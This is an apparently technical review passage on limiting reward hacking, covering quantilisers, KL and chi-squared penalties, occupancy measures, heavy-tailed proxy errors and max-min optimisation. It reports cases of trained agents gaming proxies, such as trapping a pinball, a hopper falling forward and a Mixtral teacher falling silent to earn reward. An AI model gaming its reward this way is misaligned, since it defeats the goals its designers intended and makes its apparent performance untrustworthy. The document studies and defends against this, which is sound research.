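An older method, the quantiliser, limits the damage without using a correlation. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser ranks the base policy's options by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

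The fraction q is measured by probability, so an option that the base policy often chooses takes up more of the top 10% than one it rarely chooses. Let B(a) be the probability that the base policy chooses option a. The quantiliser starts with the option that scores highest on the proxy and works downwards, giving each option a probability of B(a)/q until the total reaches 1. The last option included may get less than B(a)/q, and the options below it get zero. With q = 1, the quantiliser behaves like the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it ends up choosing only the highest-scoring option that the base policy ever chooses.

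To see what this guarantees, suppose each option has a hidden cost c(a), the amount by which the proxy overrates it. The cost can be any size but is never negative. The quantiliser chooses option a with probability Q(a), which is at most B(a)/q, so its expected cost is

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. This bound requires non-negative costs, because raising the probability of an option with a negative cost would lower the total.

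In the three-answer example, the proxy and true rewards differ only for exploiting answers, where the gap is 3 − (−10) = 13. The base policy produces these answers one time in a thousand, so its expected gap is 0.013.

| q | Failed | Good | Exploiting | Proxy return | Expected hidden cost | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% | 49.0% | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.013 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.0% | 0.2% | 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.96 |
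| 0.1 | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.02 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.20 | 1.3 | −0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 13 | −10 |

The expected cost reaches its limit in every row because exploiting answers have the highest proxy reward, so they are always among those the quantiliser samples from. Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 removes nearly all the failed answers and only doubles the share of exploiting ones. Lowering it further helps little because hardly any failed answers are left to replace, while the hidden cost keeps growing. Once q falls below about 0.02, the quantiliser does worse than the base policy.

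With q = 0.5 the quantiliser also does better than the reweighted policy, which had a true return of 0.92. Reweighting increases an answer's share in line with its proxy reward, so it most favours answers that exploit the proxy. The quantiliser multiplies the share of every accepted answer by the same factor, except at the cut-off, so a very high proxy reward brings no extra advantage.

Taylor proved that quantilisers are the best policies with this kind of guarantee. Carey (2019) gives a version of the proof in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. Suppose a policy uses only the base policy's options and makes at least one of them ten times as likely as the base policy does, but none more than that. In the worst case, all the hidden harm comes from an option whose probability has risen tenfold, so the policy's expected harm is ten times the base policy's. A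 quantiliser with q = 0.1 has the same worst case, but it gives the options with the highest proxy rewards as much probability as the tenfold limit allows. No other policy within that limit can therefore have a higher proxy return.

The same argument gives a guarantee for best-of-n, which developers already use with language models. Each of the n draws has probability B(a) of producing answer a, so the chance that a is chosen is at most n·B(a). The expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times the base policy's. In the example, choosing the best of ten answers gives a true return of 0.89, about the same as a quantiliser with q = 0.1.

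### Hidden errors in both directions

The guarantee for quantilisers assumes that the proxy never underrates anything. Carey studies what happens without this assumption. He calls the difference between true and proxy reward the implicit reward, and supposes that its average under the base policy is at least −k. This describes a teacher whose instructions are incomplete but whose demonstrations are good enough to make up for it. If the implicit reward of an option is never higher than c, then the quantiliser's expected implicit reward is at least

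−k/q − c·(1 − q)/q

With c = 0, this is the original guarantee. With c = 1 and q = 0.1, the possible loss grows by 9, because hidden benefits in common behaviour can offset, on average, much larger hidden harms in rare behaviour. Suppose failed and good answers are each worth 1 more than the proxy indicates, and exploiting answers are worth 999 less. The average implicit reward under the base policy is 0.999 − 0.999 = 0, so the demonstrations look adequate. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 produces exploiting answers 1% of the time, and its average implicit reward is 0.99 − 9.99 = −9.

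Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. If the reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, depending on the case, and never from a quantiliser in between. Full optimisation can be reasonable here because the lower limit caps the possible loss, however rare the behaviour is.

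The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues allows errors of any size in both directions and still offers a guarantee to policies other than imitation. It is compatible with Carey's result because the two make different assumptions about the base policy's behaviour. Carey limits the average error, so positive and negative errors can cancel out. The theorem instead assumes a correlation between the two rewards, which prevents this cancelling by limiting the average squared error between their standardised values. In the example with the concealed cost of 999, the correlation is about −0.14, so the proxy doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

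The more useful guarantee depends on what the designers know. In the three-answer example, the correlation alone guarantees that the quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a true return of at least 0.75. If the designers know instead that the proxy never underrates an answer, and that the base policy's expected hidden cost is 0.013, they can subtract ten times that cost from the proxy return of 1.02. This gives a higher minimum of 0.89, which equals the true return. But the expected hidden cost is no easier to estimate than r, because it depends just as much on rare answers.

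### Quantilisers in practice

Carey tested quantilisers on three altered versions of standard simulated tasks:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley quickly, and the proxy was how far to the right it was. The full optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. The full optimiser leaned forward and fell over.
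- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, but the designer was supposed to dislike one way of earning it, which was to trap the ball between two bumpers. The full optimiser trapped the ball.

People played each task to provide demonstrations. The quantilisers were neural networks that learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with full optimisers.

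The quantilisers got a higher true reward than the full optimisers in all three tasks. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitation in Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Video Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, since trapping the ball could only lower the true reward. Carey points out that the quantilisers had only a sample of demonstrations and that the networks only approximated the ideal quantiliser. These were small experiments with methods from 2019, so they are better evidence that quantilising avoids the worst results than that it improves on imitation.

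A developer can approximate a quantiliser with q = 0.1 by drawing 100 answers from a language model and picking one at random from the ten with the highest proxy scores. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a design that people could build. That seems too pessimistic for single answers from a language model, but it fits better when a system makes many decisions in a row.

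MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and a simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the base policy takes each one independently with a probability of 10%. The base policy then causes the disaster with a probability of one in ten billion. If those actions score highest on the proxy, a system that quantilises each decision separately with q = 0.1 always takes them, so the disaster is certain. Each action becomes only ten times as likely, which is within the limit for q = 0.1, but the whole sequence becomes 10¹⁰ times as likely.

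Ranking whole sequences of actions avoids this, since the probability of any sequence can then rise by a factor of at most 1/q. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequential decisions in a similar way. It assumes a hidden, non-negative cost whose average under a reference distribution is limited, and gives an algorithm that finds the right policy in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Ordinary optimisation of such problems also takes polynomial time, so in theory the extra caution does not make them much harder to solve.

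### When the guarantees give no improvement

A policy can avoid a loss without making a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems where their bound never rises above zero even though a better policy exists. One version of their counterexample has r = 0.5. Suppose a third of the questions put to an assistant are unanswerable, the assistant answers half of the others correctly, and the proxy is a user rating.

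| Outcome | Share under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |

Both returns are zero under the base policy. If the assistant replaced all its wrong answers with correct ones, the proxy return would rise to 1/3 and the true return to 2/3. But the proxy return would rise by only 0.5 per unit of distance, and at a correlation of 0.5 it must rise by more than 0.87. Replacing only some of the wrong answers gives the same ratio, so training on the penalised objective would leave the assistant unchanged.

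The correlation is low in this example partly because users give bad ratings when their questions have no answer, and the assistant can't change how often that happens. The theorem doesn't distinguish this disagreement from one the assistant could exploit. A designer who noticed the cause could apply the theorem only to the answerable questions. The two rewards have a correlation of 1 there, so any rise in the proxy return guarantees a rise in the true return.

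Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a problem for every value of r in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy. Theory alone therefore can't settle how often the method helps. They argue from experiments, described in the next section, that improvement is often possible in practice.

### Behaviour that the base policy never shows

Suppose the model in the three-answer example could also give a fourth kind of answer that never occurs under the base policy. The correlation would be 0.74 whether that answer was worth 100 or −1,000,000. Carey proves the corresponding result for quantilisers. If a policy has any chance of choosing an option outside the base policy's range, its true return has no lower limit.

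Both methods rule out behaviour that the base policy never produces. The chi-squared divergence becomes infinite for such behaviour, and a quantiliser only picks from the base policy's options. Some other ways of mixing imitation with optimisation do not rule it out. Carey mentions algorithms that add an imitation reward to the proxy reward and then choose the single action with the highest total. Where actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, the base policy's probability of any exact action is zero, so there is no guarantee that this choice limits the damage.

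Ruling out unfamiliar behaviour also rules out unfamiliar solutions. If the only way to improve on the base policy is to do something it never does, neither method can find the improvement. Language models usually give every possible answer at least a tiny probability, but the same problem remains for very rare answers. To reliably choose a brilliant solution that the base policy produces once in a million attempts, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million. Its expected hidden cost could then be a million times the base policy's. The guarantee depends on how rare a behaviour is, and brilliant solutions can be as rare as exploits. MIRI accepts that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems.

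The protection also depends on what counts as familiar. A common objection to systems that aim for a merely good result is that they might get it by building a full optimiser to do the work. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will avoid this if such delegation is unusual under the base policy. It may be unusual under a base policy modelled on office workers, but software engineers run optimisation programs every day. For a quantiliser based on their behaviour, building an optimiser would be an ordinary action, and the guarantee would give little protection against it.

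### Dependence on the quality of the base policy

Both guarantees compare the new policy with the base policy, so their value depends on how good the base policy is. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is close to the best possible policy, then any policy with a bound of at least zero is at least as close. But if the base policy is poor, a policy can satisfy the theorem and be equally poor.

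A quantiliser may do worse than the base policy, because the guarantee allows the hidden cost to grow. MIRI's announcement gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. If the base policy imitates human traders, and one in a million of their strategies would cause a crash, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses such a strategy at most one time in 10,000. That may be an acceptable risk for a single decision. If the figure is one in 200 instead, the same quantiliser could cause a crash half the time.

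## How should closeness be measured, and when does the usual penalty fail?

Developers who train language models by RLHF usually measure closeness with the KL divergence, which they can calculate from the probabilities that the two policies give to each answer. They multiply it by a number β, which sets the strength of the penalty, and subtract it from the proxy return:

maximise J(π, R̃) − β · KL(π‖π_base)

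The base policy is typically the same model before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate example answers. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, staying close to the base policy also helps to keep the model's language at a reasonable quality. (Some developers now leave the penalty out, as a later section describes.)

### Why the KL penalty is lenient towards rare answers

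The policy that maximises this objective has a simple formula:

π*(a) = π_base(a) · exp(R̃(a)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. The formula comes from rearranging the objective into

β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*, which makes the second term zero.

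The failed, good and exploiting answers in the three-answer example have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 0.55, the exponential multiplies their shares by 1, 6.2 and 234 before we divide by Z. The table compares the resulting policy with the reweighted policy from the previous section, which gives the largest possible proxy gain for its chi-squared divergence.

| Policy | Failed | Good | Exploiting | Proxy return | True return | KL | Chi-squared |
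|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50.9% | 49.0% | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Best under the KL penalty | 13.5% | 80.3% | 6.2% | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.2 |
| Chi-squared reweighting | 1.3% | 98.1% | 0.6% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.0 |

The two trained policies have almost the same proxy return, but the KL policy gives ten times as many exploiting answers and does worse than the base policy. A designer who monitored only the KL divergence would still think the KL policy was safer, because its divergence is lower.

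*GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, compares pairs of outputs to show where the harm comes from. The KL solution multiplies the ratio between two outputs' shares by exp((R̃₁ − R̃₂)/β), whether or not the proxy ranks them correctly. When comparing exploiting answers with good ones, this factor is exp(2/0.55), or about 38. Under chi-squared reweighting, an answer's multiplier rises linearly with its proxy reward, and the ratio between the same two shares is multiplied by only 3.

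The difference comes from how steeply each penalty rises as an answer becomes more common. Suppose an answer is k times as common as under the base policy. If its share increases slightly, the KL penalty rises at a rate that grows with ln k, while the chi-squared penalty rises at a rate that grows with k. As k goes from 10 to 1,000, the KL rate increases by only 4.6, but the chi-squared rate becomes a hundred times as high.

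In this example, raising β improves the true return only up to β = 1.1, where it peaks at about 0.61. A penalty strong enough to suppress the exploiting answers also leaves 29% of answers failed. If β is below about 0.68, the trained policy does worse than the base policy. The example is unfavourable to KL because the proxy gives its highest reward to a rare, harmful answer. If the proxy ranked all three answers correctly, the KL penalty's leniency would do no harm.

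Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also argue that the KL penalty is too weak, but they start from a different problem. They assume that people's preferences do reflect the true reward, and ask how well a model can learn from a limited set of comparisons. Their measure of how well the data cover a policy is the average probability ratio, called the coverage coefficient:

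C = E_π[π(a)/π_base(a)]

This is the chi-squared divergence plus 1, so it is 5.2 for the KL policy in the table and 2.0 for the reweighted one. With standard methods, the amount of data needed can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could adopt. Huang and colleagues prove that a chi-squared penalty removes this dependence. The trained model then performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and is never much worse than the base policy.

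The new method changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the base policy, and treats β times the logarithm of that ratio as the answer's reward. It then trains the model to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The new method replaces the logarithm with the ratio plus its logarithm. If the comparisons imply that one answer should score 5β more than another whose probability has not changed, DPO has to make the first answer e⁵, or about 148, times as common as it was under the base policy. With the new formula, 4.5 times is enough, so a misleading comparison does less damage.

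The guarantee assumes that the probability of preferring an answer depends on the difference in rewards, as in the usual formula for reward models. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have the same guarantee for every kind of preference.

### Similar actions can lead to different outcomes

The usual penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation, whereas the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues compares the policies' occupancy measures, which also record the situations they bring about. In the insulin simulator, the researchers show a policy whose actions stay close to the base policy's, but which is more likely to give slightly less insulin because the proxy rewards saving money. The small shortfalls add up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

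Two policies can be close at each step and still differ substantially in how long they leave a patient's glucose out of range. Suppose a patient starts in the healthy range, and at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of giving too small a dose, after which glucose stays out of range. With a discount factor of 0.99, the patient spends about 50% of the discounted time out of range. A cheaper policy with a 2% chance of giving too small a dose raises this to 66%, although the KL divergence between the two policies at each step is only 0.004. If the chances are 0.1% and 0.2% instead, and the discount factor is 0.999, the divergence at each step falls to 0.0004, but the discounted time out of range still rises from 50% to 67%.

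Laidlaw and colleagues use this effect to prove that penalties on actions offer no general guarantee. Their theorem covers almost every way of measuring the divergence between action distributions, and any fixed rule for turning the average divergence into a penalty. For each such penalty, there is a problem where a policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true return than the base policy.

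However, the theorem concerns the average divergence per step. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that without discounting, a KL penalty on every action is equivalent to a KL penalty on whole trajectories, meaning everything that happens from start to finish. In the glucose example, the cheaper policy makes about 50 decisions before the patient leaves the healthy range, and about 500 in the version with smaller probabilities. The total divergence is about 0.2 in both cases, so a limit on the total would not weaken as the steps became smaller. Because it uses KL, it would still be lenient towards rare behaviour.

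For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, comparing actions is the same as comparing occupancy measures, because the model doesn't affect which prompts arrive. For the KL divergence, this also holds when each word counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of words leads to any given text. But an agent that uses tools or talks to people can reach the same situation in many ways, and chance affects what happens next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two comparisons to differ for such agents, but did not test any of them.

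### Experiments with the two kinds of penalty

Designers can't calculate the divergence between occupancy measures directly in a complex simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network, the discriminator, trained to classify whether a situation and action came from the new policy or the base policy. A perfect discriminator would output the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's probabilities under the two policies. The researchers subtract a penalty based on this ratio from the proxy reward at each step, train the policy for a while, then retrain the discriminator on the new behaviour.

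They tested this in the five settings they had used to check their definition of reward hacking. The table gives median true returns over five training runs.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
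| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The chi-squared penalty on occupancy did better than the KL penalty on actions in every setting. For the language model, occupancy and actions are equivalent, so the two penalties differ only in the divergence. In the insulin and traffic settings, the chi-squared penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the epidemic setting it closed only 11%, so avoiding reward hacking achieved little of the possible improvement there.

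Other combinations show how much of the gain came from changing the divergence and how much from comparing occupancy instead of actions. For insulin, a chi-squared penalty on actions gave −74,800, no better than KL on actions. A KL penalty on occupancy gave −48,900, almost as good as chi-squared on occupancy, so nearly all the gain came from comparing occupancy. In the tomato grid, KL on occupancy reached only 6.86, so the choice of divergence mattered much more. In the epidemic, the best median, −10.24, came from a KL penalty that compared only situations, not actions.

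These results make every method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose each one's best penalty coefficient by looking at the true return, which a designer relying on a proxy usually can't do. A wrong coefficient can remove most of a penalty's benefit. In traffic, setting the coefficient for the chi-squared occupancy penalty to a quarter of its best value gave a median true return of −54,350, almost as bad as using no penalty.

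The theorem does suggest a coefficient, σ_R̃·√(1 − r²), which a designer who knew nothing about r could replace with its highest possible value, σ_R̃. The researchers happened to test this value. With it, the chi-squared occupancy penalty gave −1,850 in traffic, −12.20 in the epidemic and 7.99 in the tomato grid, all at least slightly better than the base policy. But it gave −113,300 for insulin, much worse than the base policy's −72,600. The theorem rules out a loss for a policy that really maximises the objective with this coefficient, so the fault probably lies in training or the estimated divergence.

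The divergence is hard to estimate because a few enormous probability ratios can dominate the average. Laidlaw and colleagues capped the discriminator's contribution to the reward because training crashed without a cap, and they dropped the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the chi-squared divergence. These steps keep training stable but weaken the response to extreme ratios, which is the main reason for using chi-squared.

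For the language model, chi-squared's main advantage was that the coefficient mattered less. The researchers tried nine coefficients for each divergence, with the largest 10,000 times the smallest. Chi-squared beat the base policy with five of them and KL with only two. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to compare the best policies' answers with the base policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL, but one of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of its comparisons, while no chi-squared run fell below 52.0%. The model had just 1.4 billion parameters, so this is modest evidence about current systems.

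*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less favourable results. In four small grid environments, it compared a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the true reward and a policy that hacked the proxy. It tested whether any penalty coefficient would give the policy trained on the true reward the highest penalised score. With one method of choosing actions, such a coefficient existed in all ten runs for one environment and in none for the other three. With a more random method, it existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four environments for the chi-squared penalty, and in 40%, 50%, 0% and 0% for the KL penalty.

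The penalty fails in these cases because no coefficient ranks the good policy first. If the hacking policy is further from the safe policy than the good one is, such a coefficient exists only if the good policy gains more proxy reward per unit of distance than the hacking policy does. Suppose the good policy gains 3 at a distance of 1 and the hacking policy gains 10 at a distance of 2. The coefficient must be above 7 to rank the good policy above the hacking policy, but below 3 to rank it above the safe policy. This test is stricter than what Laidlaw and colleagues promise. It considers only three policies, and some policy between the safe and the good one might still be an improvement.

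### Proxies that sometimes make enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a very small KL divergence may not limit the proxy return when the proxy has heavy tails. Let T(t) be the probability that an answer from the base policy has a proxy reward above t. The proxy is heavy-tailed if T(t) eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails, while normal distributions have light ones.

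Their proof constructs a policy that nearly always behaves like the base policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers above it to c/t, where c is a fixed number, keeping those answers' relative shares the same. Each of them earns more than t, so together they add about c or more to the proxy return. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/T(t))

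With a heavy tail, ln(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The gain in proxy return doesn't shrink, and c can be arbitrarily large.

For example, let T(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the probability of an extreme answer from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With a threshold of one million, it raises the probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and the divergence is only 0.0003. The proxy return rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the tail were light, with T(t) = e^(−t), the divergence would stay close to 10 however high the threshold was.

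The true return gains almost nothing from this if the true reward has light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward then approaches the base policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero. The designers would see an excellent proxy return from a model that is hardly better than before. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the problem is more likely when developers adjust β to keep the KL divergence at a fixed target. Training may then make the rare answers more extreme and sacrifice the quality of the others.

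Selecting answers by their proxy score has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the best of 10,000 answers had a higher true value than the best of 100 because the errors were normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues consider selecting answers that score above a threshold, as a quantiliser does. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, the selected answers' average true reward falls back to the base policy's as the threshold rises, because almost every very high score comes from a huge error.

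The theory is more encouraging when the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward also has no upper limit, the true return rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Independence is essential here, as a counterexample in the paper shows. True rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores answers correctly if their true reward is below −1 or above 1, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to all the others. A proxy score of 10 then almost certainly belongs to an ordinary answer with a large error, because a true reward of 10 is far rarer. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward of the selected answers approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but ordinary answers with a true reward near 1 need the smallest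 error to pass, so they come to dominate.)

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only 0.02 in proxy return.

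These reward models therefore looked light-tailed, although no search can cover all possible texts, and a light-tailed proxy doesn't strictly prove that its errors are light-tailed. But Gao and colleagues had found that the true reward fell under heavy optimisation, which independent, light-tailed errors can't explain. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors probably depend on the true reward, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF.

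One remedy is to limit the proxy reward to a fixed range. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 can raise the proxy return by at most about 0.012. But the limits can make the proxy wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent. If its reward has a cap and a floor, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

A chi-squared penalty also works if the errors have a finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can change the average error by at most the errors' standard deviation times √χ². In the example with T(t) = 1/t³, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 at a threshold of 1,000 and 100 million at a threshold of one million, so the penalty grows while the KL penalty vanishes. This protection disappears if the variance is infinite. With T(t) = 1/t^1.5 and c = 10, the chi-squared divergence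 is about 0.1 at a threshold of one million and keeps falling as the threshold rises. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues excludes this case because it uses the proxy's standard deviation. Measuring KL on occupancy instead of actions doesn't help, because the weakness is in KL itself.

### Base policies that are unsafe or uncertain

A penalty, like a quantiliser, protects less when the base policy itself does harm. Suppose exploiting answers make up 1% of the base policy's output in the three-answer example, instead of 0.1%, and good answers still make up 49%. The correlation between proxy and true reward falls from 0.74 to about −0.02, so the theorem no longer applies. The same chi-squared reweighting now raises the share of exploiting answers to 5.5% and lowers the true return from 0.39 to 0.37.

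A less obvious problem arises when the base policy only imitates someone trustworthy, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A language model's base policy, for example, predicts what people would write. Suppose that people never take a certain dangerous action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because the action can't be ruled out. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitator looks excellent by that measure. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

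Uncertainty is greatest in new situations, and a system pursuing reward can exploit it. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it copies and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. One hypothesis might be that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, then do whatever maximises the proxy reward. Until that event occurs, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that people always behave normally, so past data cannot distinguish the two.

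Suppose the imitator gives this hypothesis a weight of one in a million. If the event occurs, a new policy can act on the hypothesis from then on at a total KL divergence of at most ln(1,000,000), or about 14. The weight depends on how much longer a program for this hypothesis is than one for ordinary behaviour. Maximising a reward is simple to describe, so the extra length may be small. More data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

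They also show that total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities, would be worse than KL. If it is limited instead, only actions that maximise the proxy return become more likely than under the base policy, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. They don't analyse chi-squared. In the example, the chi-squared limit that allows the same change of behaviour would be about a million, compared with 14 for KL, so chi-squared could be a much stronger deterrent.

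Cohen and colleagues tested part of this theory on conversations with several turns. They trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, while the original Mixtral played the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They used a budget because they could not find a constant penalty per token that worked. A weak penalty had no effect once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, and a strong one stopped it from learning.

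The agents learned to stay silent as the teacher because this encouraged empty replies from the student, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Falling silent used much of the divergence budget at the start, but staying silent used almost none, because Mixtral then assigned a high probability to more silence. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the original model to the agent 85% of the time with a budget of 10, and 89% with a budget of 20. The smaller budget therefore did less damage, but the teacher was still clearly worse.

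A KL budget of 10 roughly corresponds to making something 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent had probably moved further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

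The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The theorem's policies are simple because they maximise the reward, which is not why silence is simple. The ideal imitator also allows for a far wider range of possibilities than any real language model. Still, the test shows that an agent can use a limited budget to switch to a simple pattern early and then follow it using little more of that budget. It is also the closest of these experiments to a multi-step language agent, since the tests of occupancy penalties used control tasks and small grids.

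Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis allows. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the base policy gives it 0%. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, this base policy never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people do. A KL penalty towards it is therefore at least as strict as one towards the people's own policy.

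The chance of asking for help shrinks towards zero over time, though a person may still need to be available when the system is in an unfamiliar situation. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such a base policy for a language model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability that any of them assigns might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might fail to account for the same possibility.

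## What if the system plans for the worst true reward the proxy allows?

The pessimistic base policy that Cohen and colleagues propose assumes the worst about what trusted people would do. Designers can also assume the worst about the reward. They list every true reward that fits what they know, work out how badly each policy could do under any of them, and choose the policy whose worst result is best. This is max-min optimisation:

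maximise over π: min J(π, R), with R ranging over all true rewards considered possible

In the three-answer example, a model gives failed, good or exploiting answers. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward for each kind of answer, but know that under the base policy the true reward has a mean of 0.48, a standard deviation of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy. Exactly two sets of true rewards fit these facts.

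| Answer | Share under the base policy | Proxy reward | First possible true reward | Second possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 50.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Good | 49.0% | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Exploiting | 0.1% | 3 | −10 | 15.3 |

The first set is the one used so far. Under the second, the answers that look like exploits are in fact brilliant. Three facts about ordinary behaviour aren't enough to tell which set is correct, because such answers are so rare.

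| Policy | True return, first set | True return, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Good answers only | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Best under the chi-squared penalty | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Max-min policy | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Full optimisation of the proxy | −10 | 15.3 |

The max-min policy gives 99.4% good answers and 0.6% exploiting ones. It keeps a few exploiting answers as a hedge, since they are worth a great deal if the second set is correct. Designers who knew the first set was correct would drop the exploiting answers and get a return of 1.

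### How the worst case becomes a penalty

Max-min optimisation sounds quite different from staying close to a base policy, but it often leads to the same kind of objective. Suppose the designers know only that the proxy is wrong by at most c for any situation and action, and they want to be sure of an improvement on the base policy. The worst true reward is then c lower than the proxy for everything the new policy does more often than the base policy, and c higher for everything it does less often. The guaranteed gain is

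proxy gain − c · Σ |μ_π − μ_base|

so the fear of a bad true reward has become a penalty for changing behaviour.

If the designers used the return itself instead of the gain over the base policy, the worst case would subtract c from every policy's proxy return. The ranking of policies would stay the same, so max-min optimisation would be equivalent to optimising the proxy in full.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) works out the penalty for a more realistic set, which contains every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the base policy's behaviour. The paper fixes the true reward's average and standard deviation under the base policy, but designers don't need to know either number, because changing them shifts or rescales the worst case for all policies alike.

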